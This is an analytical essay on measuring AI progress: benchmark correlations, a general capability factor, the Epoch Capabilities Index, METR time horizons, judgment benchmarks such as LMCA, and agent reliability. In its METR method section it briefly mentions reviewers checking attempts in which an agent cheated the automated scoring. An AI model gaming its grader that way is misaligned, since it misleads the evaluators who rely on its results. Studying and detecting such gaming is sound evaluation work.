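These results weaken the argument that AI can't improve at judgment tasks because the answers are hard to check. People wrote the grading criteria, but a model no stronger than the one being trained did all the grading during training. The results provide no evidence of transfer, however, because Motwani and colleagues trained and tested each model on one kind of task. If this approach keeps working, AI could become broadly capable one field at a time, without the transfer that proponents of the cumulative view expect.

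Evidence about combining and extending rubrics is limited. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a mixture of checkable rewards and rubric rewards beat either alone. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on a few hundred prompts with complicated instructions, then tested it on nine other types of instruction. Performance did not fall on eight of them, and the largest gain was 4.5 percentage points.

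### Small models and nearby tests

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was brief. Each of Yin and colleagues' main runs took about three hours on eight processors. NVIDIA's long run trained a smaller model but used several hundred times as much processor time. Larger models gained more in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues, so results from small models may understate how much the same training would improve a leading commercial model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls for larger trials across more model sizes and real-world tasks to find out whether rubric training can produce gains as large as those in checkable subjects.

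Another weakness is that nearly all the controlled transfer experiments used one family of models, Qwen. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier studies in which random or even wrong rewards raised mathematics scores, often strongly in Qwen but much less in other families. Some of the apparent transfer into mathematics may therefore be specific to Qwen.

The tests also resemble the training tasks. Even on the judgment tasks, the model gives a single reply, such as a story or health advice, that a reader can assess within minutes. None requires a model to choose a research direction and find out a year later whether it was a good one. Motwani and colleagues outline a way to apply their method to research and planning, one stage at a time, but they haven't tried it. Finding out whether the best models lag or level off on such work requires direct comparisons with experts.

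Researchers also can't easily tell how much a test differs from what a model was trained on. Bhatia could predict where the puzzle model would be weak by calculating how rarely an easy board would turn up among a million random ones. But researchers have to guess when a base model has learned from a vast collection of text. Cheng and colleagues, for example, supposed that Qwen had been trained on plenty of mathematics and few logic puzzles.

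## Statistics of benchmark scores: one general ability or several

The training experiments mostly used small models from one family. Published benchmark scores also cover the large commercial models, and they help answer the simpler question of whether a model that outscores others in mathematics is usually better at other things too.

Models that rank high on one benchmark mostly rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

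The cumulative view predicts this pattern, because an improvement that spreads from task to task would raise all the scores. But a developer who worked on every subject separately would produce the same pattern.

### Extracting a common factor

The method comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor, *g*, to account for it. Researchers now treat AI models as the test-takers. Here is an invented example with six models:

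| Model | Year | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that all the tests are on the same footing.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. Here all three are 0.92.
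3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, or general factor. Here the three weights are equal, so a model's factor score depends only on its average.
4. Calculate what share of all the variation this sum accounts for. When *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. Here it is (1 + 2 × 0.92)/3, or 95%.

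One number per model thus summarises the table almost perfectly, but the table gives no evidence that skill at one subject helps with another. Within each year, the model that leads in one subject trails in the other two, and the correlations between subjects are −0.5. The general factor comes entirely from the 40-point rise between 2024 and 2026, which could have any cause.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

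Real tables have many gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They filled in the picture with a formula that Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

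C_m is the capability of model *m*, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises above difficulty, the expected score approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve, and α_b sets its steepness.

GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of σ(−1.2), or 23%, and GPT-5 a score of σ(1.95), or 88%. In practice, a program starts from the known scores and adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the formula reproduces those scores as closely as possible. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test through other models and benchmarks that link them.

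The published index adjusts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated Claude Fable 5's score at about 162, plus or minus roughly three points.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures what a model can do, but chose one for simplicity. Their formula works fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors follow the developers' priorities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

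A steadily rising ECI is not evidence that models have only one underlying ability, because the formula assumes a single ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field.

### How much one factor explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. Across 77 openly available base models, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and the first three for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, and did so accurately using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

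Later results vary widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the figure was 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the figure at about half, using benchmarks created since 2023 and estimating missing scores from those of similar models.

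These differences don't show that general ability is growing or shrinking, because the share depends heavily on which models and tests are included. The share is typically 40% to 60% in human test batteries, but the comparison doesn't show that AI is more general than people. A sample of models spanning several years of rapid progress is like a sample of people ranging from toddlers to graduates, in which nearly all abilities would rise together.

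*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among later ones, as developers began to specialise in reasoning. The fall is very weak evidence because the later group contains only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated tests would often produce a first component above 50%.

The same paper subtracts the general factor and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative. The subtraction makes this almost inevitable, because when five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25. The paper's average is −0.24, so the negative correlations are weak evidence for its interpretation that specialisation is hidden beneath general ability. The tests that still go together are more informative. Competition mathematics remained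 linked to graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic to short programming exercises.

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers as agents and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This component seems to reflect a company's priorities more than a natural division between mental abilities.

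### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Scores then rise together because computation, data and staff increase together. The cumulative view depends on something close to the deep world.

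One way to test this is to remove the effect of time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and measures how far each model is above or below the line at its release date. In the invented table, this kind of adjustment would leave only negative correlations. For the real models, the average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation. Models that scored above the trend in one subject usually did so in the others.

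That rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which release date alone explains the pattern. However, two models released in the same month may have been trained with very different amounts of computation. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the general component rises almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Those base models were trained only to predict text, not separately for each benchmark, which is a point in favour of the deep world. But the text covered many subjects, and a model with more computation could have learned each of them separately.

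Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for the number of parameters instead. This lowered the average correlation between scores on 19 sets of reasoning problems from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size explains some of the overlap but not most of it.

Kearns also reports that a new analysis replaced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation, with two factors that accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns considers the original factor largely a stand-in for model size. But the new analysis both controlled for size and converted the scores using an S-shaped curve like the one in the ECI. With the conversion alone, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the conversion split the general factor, not the control for size. Whether models appear to have one main ability or two can therefore depend on how researchers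 convert the scores.

A better comparison would repeat the controlled training experiments at the scale of a commercial product. One large model could get extra practice in mathematics and another the same amount in law, and then both could take tests in subjects neither had practised. The first model should improve in those subjects too if mathematics practice builds a shared ability, but its advantage should be limited to mathematics and closely related subjects if each skill needs its own training.

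Outsiders can't do this, so Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But nobody can tell which tasks are unusual for a model without knowing its training data. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, which could bias the choice.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude's mathematical results in 2026 suggest the weakness didn't last, but benchmark scores can't show whether specific training or general improvement removed it. Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue as long as developers can pay for it.

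### Weaknesses that all models share

Correlations between benchmark scores depend on differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, and the test contributes nothing to the general factor. A table of benchmarks can therefore have a strong general factor even if all the models lack some basic human ability.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They chose ten areas using a standard classification of human mental abilities and gave each a maximum of ten points.

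| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 improved broadly, in seven areas. But neither model could store new information from its experience and use it later, as people do when they learn a colleague's preferences. The low scores for speed are surprising for software, but the speed tests include reaction times and moving a mouse pointer, as well as reading and arithmetic.

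Because each area has a maximum score, superhuman skill in mathematics can't make up for missing memory. The total weights ten areas equally, and a different list of areas would give a different percentage, but the score for memory would still be zero.

The project's website listed no newer models in August 2026, so no current system has a comparable profile. A later result comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests a related ability by putting an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Better supporting software can thus overcome what looks like a large weakness in the model. But keeping track of one task is much easier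 than remembering its lessons in a different task a month later.

### Which measures sped up

If gains in one area feed into others, progress might speed up across many kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, a combined mathematics index, time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR, and the machine-learning programming test WeirdML. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Epoch AI used the logarithm of these horizons because they have grown roughly exponentially.

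For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is uncertain.

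Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, gains from training did not carry over well even to another kind of programming. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

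Epoch AI also warns that the three faster measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where a program can check the answers. Progress on judgment tasks may not have sped up in the same way. The cumulative view predicts the acceleration, but the narrow view predicts it equally well for checkable tasks.

### Why no scale has equal steps

We can say that progress is speeding up only if we measure it on a scale where every step is the same size. Celsius is such a scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

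In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines how much capability a rise in score represents. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Another reasonable S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, would make the second gain in capability about a fifth smaller than the first. Lewis says that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, so the data don't establish which gains in capability are equal.

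Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself, and worries more that people design benchmarks to suit the models of the day. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they spread the scores of similar models further apart. They also concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The apparent acceleration in the ECI may partly come from these changes in the tests.

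METR's time horizon could have a similar fault. Its shortest tasks come mostly from one collection and its longer tasks from another, and the second collection probably separates models more sharply. Progress seems to speed up at about the point where the second collection starts to supply most of the tasks. Lewis therefore doubts that the ECI and the time horizon independently confirm each other, but concedes that the case is far from conclusive. The steady trend on WeirdML fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well.

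The choice of scale can greatly change how fast AI seems to be improving. In Ho and colleagues' data, each extra unit of capability goes with a time horizon about 40 times as long, so a straight line on a chart of capability becomes an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. That increase was larger than all previous AI progress combined when measured in minutes, but it was about 1.3 doublings.

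Lewis leans towards using doublings as the unit, because the time people need also grows very quickly with difficulty. Lewis expects to recall an answer from the times tables much faster than a child could work it out, but to need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. The data don't determine which unit to use, and minutes may be better for an employer who cares about time.

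The ranking of models is much more reliable than the distances between them. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and simple ranks. A higher score is still reasonable evidence that a model is better at the kind of work tested. An upward-bending curve is weaker evidence that gains in some AI skills are improving others, because a different scale could straighten it. Comparing a model with an expert on the same task avoids this problem, because the scale's spacing doesn't affect which of them does better.

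## Timed comparisons with experts: checkable tasks and tasks of judgment

METR bases its time horizons on tasks it gives to both skilled people and AI models. Until late 2026, nearly all of these tasks were checkable, and most involved programming. In November, METR added some tasks of judgment, and even the newest models fall short on them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

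1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates.
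3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any in which the agent cheated the scoring.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a four-hour task.

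A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on a particular one. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

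A set of short tasks is also not equivalent to one long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of a model could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. It also found that horizons were growing faster, doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

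*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder checkable tasks. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as it did before, it would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

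### How precise the horizons are

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew sweeping conclusions from just 14 tasks. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four. No smooth curve fits both results well, and the curve METR fitted crossed 50% at 59 minutes.

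METR's January update increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon still ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The November tasks are longer, and their human times are also mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

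The standard curve for estimating AI time horizons assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range the assumption roughly held. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One of the measure's main authors at METR agreed that a more flexible curve would be better, but said there were too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

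GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, so models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years. An easy stretch could explain growth since then only if the newer tasks also have one.

Errors in the human times tend to affect METR's time horizons more than the doubling time. If METR had recorded every task as twice its true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times imply, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

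An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, they would finish faster than a typical professional, and recent AI progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

### What the tasks leave out

A different objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of METR's original tasks. METR largely agrees with the objection. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored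 automatically. According to Faisal, OpenAI said in the same week as METR's November report that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises people who apply results on software tasks to thinking in general. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. In 2025, horizons in mathematics were about as long as in software, but on tasks that required looking at a computer screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. So the measure is much better evidence of how fast AI is improving in several fields than it is evidence that AI can do any job of a given length.

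Even within software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that models did no better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones, though price should roughly follow hours of work. METR's author didn't know why.

The same author says a harder problem to fix is that AI companies train heavily on tasks a program can score. A benchmark of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate what models can do on other kinds of tasks, however carefully METR chooses the benchmark's tasks. To measure the overstatement, METR needed tasks that no program can score.

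### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Earlier tests of single models had suggested a gap between checkable tasks and tasks of judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

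METR tested judgment more directly in its November report. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the AI designs useful. It also reports, in apparent conflict, that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar".

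Faisal also reports both results, and describes the first as a failure to produce anything good enough for METR to use. Most likely, "the bar" is a standard of quality, and a design must do more than meet it to be useful. Although METR still had no use for the best designs, they came much closer to its standard than those of a year before. Neither account defines the bar, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

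Neither account includes a human baseline, the share of designs METR would accept from an outside expert with the same instructions. That share might be low, because researchers turn down many of one another's ideas. If it were one in 20, the failure of a handful of AI designs would be weak evidence that AI is worse than experts, but if it were one in two, the gap would be large.

The other task, scoring the quality of philosophical arguments, does include a human comparison, and models did this less well than people. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't yet calculate anything like a doubling time for them.

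### A longer record from LMCA

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a larger benchmark of the same kind of skill, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which covers several years. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 560 short texts that each defend a position, with 1,461 arguments against them. The subjects include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI.

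A text might argue that eating meat is wrong because farming causes animals pain. One objection could be that plants might feel pain too, and another that the argument doesn't apply to painless farming. The experts and the model each judge how strong, correct and central each objection is, and give it an overall rating. The experts don't have to agree about eating meat to do this.

According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Rating every argument ten points too high doesn't lower a model's score, as long as the model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones as the experts do. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

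The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, weighted at 60%, with two other tests weighted at 20% each. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Even if it scored 100 on the other two tests, its LMCA score must have been at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6, or 56. That is at least two-thirds of the way from random guessing to the LMCA ceiling. Index scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of flattening.

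One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments. Four to six people independently rated a set of about 50, and they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them. But a high score means that a model shares the judgment of a small group. A model with better judgment than the group would lose points for disagreeing with it, so LMCA can show AI catching up with these experts but not overtaking them. The models are also given the whole argument, whereas a researcher choosing a project must first think of the options.

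### Two years behind, or a lower plateau

Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. If LMCA scores continue their trend since 2023, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected the scores to begin levelling off near the ceiling around August 2027.

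Todd's other examples vary in how much judgment they test. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark measures "research taste" by asking a model to design experiments towards a set goal, such as adapting a model to a particular task. A model with better taste reaches the same performance with less computation. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. But people chose its goal and it has a numerical score, so it is closer to a checkable task than choosing what to study would be.

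In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-generated text to writing by famous authors more than half the time. Todd also reports that books in which AI generated over a quarter of the text now account for about 10% of book revenue. Sales are weak evidence of the quality of AI writing, since people may have written most of such a book and buyers may not know that AI wrote any of it.

Todd gives two reasons to expect the gains to continue. First, some tasks are easier to check than others, and the usual training methods should still work on the harder ones, only more slowly. Second, skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, which fits the partial transfer from mathematics to conversation in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but still expects AI to be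 superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks after four more years of present trends. Todd thinks better learning algorithms could bring this much sooner.

The philosopher Toby Ord took a different position in June 2026, when he wrote that he expects judgment tasks to follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. This could happen if training stops helping once a model has learned everything its grader can recognise. But Motwani and colleagues got their story-writing model past such a plateau by changing the grading method, so a plateau under one kind of training need not be permanent.

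### Why early scores can't settle it

Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. A simple version is

score = *C*/(1 + 2^(*m* − *t*)),

where *C* is the ceiling, *t* is the time in years and *m* is the year in which the score reaches half its ceiling. In the following invented example, checkable tasks have a ceiling of 100% and reach the halfway point in year 6. One possible curve for judgment tasks is the same but two years later. The other keeps the original timing but has a ceiling of 25%.

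| Year | Checkable tasks | Judgment, two years later | Judgment, lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 23.5% |
| 12 | 98% | 94% | 24.6% |

Early on, the score is close to *C* × 2^(*t* − *m*), so it doubles every year. A two-year delay and a ceiling four times lower each divide it by four. For the first four years, the two judgment curves stay within one percentage point of each other. On a test with 200 questions, chance typically shifts a score of 5% by about 1.5 points, so nobody could tell the curves apart. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting S-shaped curves to its time horizons. With data from only the early part of the curve, small differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

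The curves separate when the lower one's yearly gains start to shrink. Those gains peak at about four points around year 6 and fall to about two by year 9. The delayed curve is still speeding up in year 7 and gains about 17 points in year 8. A curve of this kind starts to slow at half its ceiling, so if gains began to shrink at a score of 12%, the ceiling would probably be near 25%.

With real data, LMCA scores should flatten near 85 however good the models become, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Lewis's objection about scales also applies to curves that seem to flatten, so comparing models with experts is safer. Ord's view would gain support if several generations of models, each with more training than the last, stayed below the experts by about the same amount. Todd's would gain support if models reached the expert level on many kinds of judgment task, each about two years after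 they reached it on comparable checkable tasks.

A third possibility is that judgment improves without a plateau but more slowly. If scores on judgment tasks doubled every two years instead of every year, a lag of two years would grow to four and then eight. Researchers can't rule this out with a single measurement of the lag, so they would have to measure it again as both kinds of score rise.

The evidence on judging arguments already favours a delay over a very low plateau, because the best LMCA score is at least 56 out of a possible 85 or so and the index as a whole has kept rising. AI could still plateau a little below the experts. Scores on the legal benchmark have only reached 16%, which is too low to show whether there is a ceiling. METR's two written ratings of research design, made a year apart, moved from "clearly below" to "borderline above", which is consistent with either a delay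 or a plateau.

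## Reliability: succeeding on average and succeeding every time

A model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. Few employers would accept that failure rate for payroll. Even a model that beats the average professional on a typical task may fail too often to work unsupervised, because small error rates add up over a long job.

If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A twenty-step job succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. To finish that job 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

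This assumes that any mistake ruins the job. If an agent notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its chance of finishing all twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's tasks without counting steps. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task takes people. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

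P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T₅₀),

where *t* is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models, the formula gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

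If the failure rate keeps falling, AI systems will later be able to complete the longer tasks reliably. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would be less than two years.

The formula fitted early models quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The formula fits Claude Opus 4.6 badly. In March 2026, METR put that model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour, while the formula gives 3.9 hours. If the ratio between Opus 4.6's two horizons also holds for the 27-hour models, their 80% horizon is about two and a half hours, far below the 8.7 hours in the table.

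Part of the gap comes from the curve METR fits. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. Ord's formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so a smaller gap remains. A 99% horizon is even harder to estimate. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, and a model that failed one trivial task in 50 would have no 99% horizon.

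The formula also fails on long tasks. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long (Ord's paper gives 6.25%), but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern may come simply from combining people of different ability in one graph.

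By 2026 Ord no longer held that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao shows that success curves can't establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, and its failure rate never changes during a task. Its overall 50% horizon is 2.6 hours. A single half-life of 2.6 hours would predict an 80% horizon of 50 minutes and a 7% success rate on ten-hour tasks. The mixture gives 38 minutes and 25%, and METR's data differ from the single half-life model in the same two ways.

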